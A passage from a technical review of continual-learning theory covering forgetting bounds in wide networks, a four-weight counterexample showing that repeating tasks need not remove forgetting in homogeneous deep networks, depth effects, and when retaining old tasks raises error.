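where polylog d is a power of log d, and the bound leaves out other logarithmic factors. The first term comes from chance overlaps between the new examples and the old task, which average out as n grows. The second shrinks only with the number of inputs, and the third reflects the finite width. With about d² steps of size 1, d²K examples per task and d⁸K⁴ hidden units, forgetting on both training and new data vanishes as d grows. The required width is enormous. For ten inputs and three tasks, d⁸K⁴ is about 8 billion.

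One consequence is that more data for later tasks reduces forgetting of earlier ones, even though the tasks are unrelated. Taheri and colleagues saw this in much smaller networks, including some that learned to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and then 2s from 3s. Increasing the width from 100 to 1,000 units helped on the XOR tasks, but increasing it to 10,000 made little further difference.

The guarantee agrees with the result of Evron and colleagues that tasks with inputs at right angles do not interfere. In the lazy regime, this network is a linear model whose features are products of pairs of input components. For inputs of length 1 separated by an angle θ, the overlap between two examples is therefore cos²θ instead of cos θ, which is still zero at right angles. The average of y·x·xᵀ, where y is the label, replaces Σʸˣ. For XOR, one entry of this matrix is the average of y·x₁x₂, which the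 linear formula missed.

The proof also shows that, in the lazy regime, a penalty on weight changes that treats all weights alike has the same effect as a smaller step size and does not improve the bounds. This result does not rule out a benefit when features change, as in the specialised students that elastic weight consolidation protected.

### Repeating tasks does not always help

For a one-layer linear model, repeating a fixed set of compatible tasks eventually removes forgetting. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can fail in deeper models. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by any c > 0 multiplies its output by c^r, for some fixed r. ReLU networks without biases are homogeneous, with r equal to their number of layers.

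In this setting, training on each task minimises the loss plus a very weak penalty for moving away from the previous weights. As the penalty shrinks to zero, each task moves the weights, apart from their overall scale, to the nearest point that classifies all its examples with a margin of at least 1. In a one-layer model, the points that solve a task form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. Repeatedly moving to the nearest point in each task's set leads to a joint solution, but in a deeper network the sets need not be convex.

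Their counterexample has only four weights and the output

(u₁² − v₁²)x₁ + (u₂² − v₂²)x₂

The first task has one input close to (1/9, 1), the second has one close to (1/9, −1), and both have the label +1. A joint solution has to rely on x₁, which requires u₁ to be about 3. But starting from zero, the nearest solution to the first task sets u₂ to about 1 and leaves u₁ at zero. The second task requires the opposite response to x₂, so training on it increases v₂. Training on each task therefore reverses the response to x₂ learned on the other, while u₁ stays at zero. However often the tasks alternate, the output for one of them falls short of the required margin by at least 1.5. In a one-layer model, each update would also raise the weight on x₁ a little, so alternating between the tasks would eventually reach a joint solution.

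The counterexample corrects the one-layer theory, but nonlinear activations do not cause its behaviour, because the model is equivalent to a two-layer linear network. In that network, each input feeds two hidden units, with input weights u and v and output weights u and −v. The stuck weight resembles a mode with no weight in either layer, which gradient flow cannot grow. The network keeps its plasticity, since it learns each task perfectly every time the task returns, but it never retains both tasks.

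Schliserman and colleagues also proved that if a network has smooth activations, such as squared ReLU, and its weights start close enough to a joint solution, their distance from the joint solutions shrinks exponentially as tasks repeat. This holds for tasks in a fixed cycle and, on average, for tasks in random order. Fine-tuning a large pretrained model may meet the starting condition, because the model often does fairly well on the new tasks from the start.

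The guaranteed rate depends on r/G, where G is the fastest the output can change as the weights change. G usually grows exponentially with depth while r grows only linearly, so the guarantee weakens in deeper networks. Schliserman and colleagues suggest that this explains why deeper networks tend to forget more. Graldi and colleagues attribute the same pattern to greater feature learning. In their preliminary experiments, adding layers while holding feature learning constant did not change forgetting, which favours their explanation.

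### When retaining old tasks is a disadvantage

A low rate of forgetting is useful only if the old tasks still matter. *To Retain or to Adapt?* compares a learner that trains on all tasks so far with one that starts afresh on each new task, and measures their average error on the current task during training. The learner that trains on all tasks often starts with lower error, but if the tasks conflict, it settles on a compromise between them.

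Retaining the old tasks therefore gives a higher average error than starting afresh once the new task exceeds a critical duration. Suppose starting afresh adds 50 units of error in total, while the compromise adds 0.1 units at every step. Retention then gives a lower average error only if the new task lasts less than 500 steps. The paper reports the same trade-off in deep linear networks, image classifiers and reinforcement learning.
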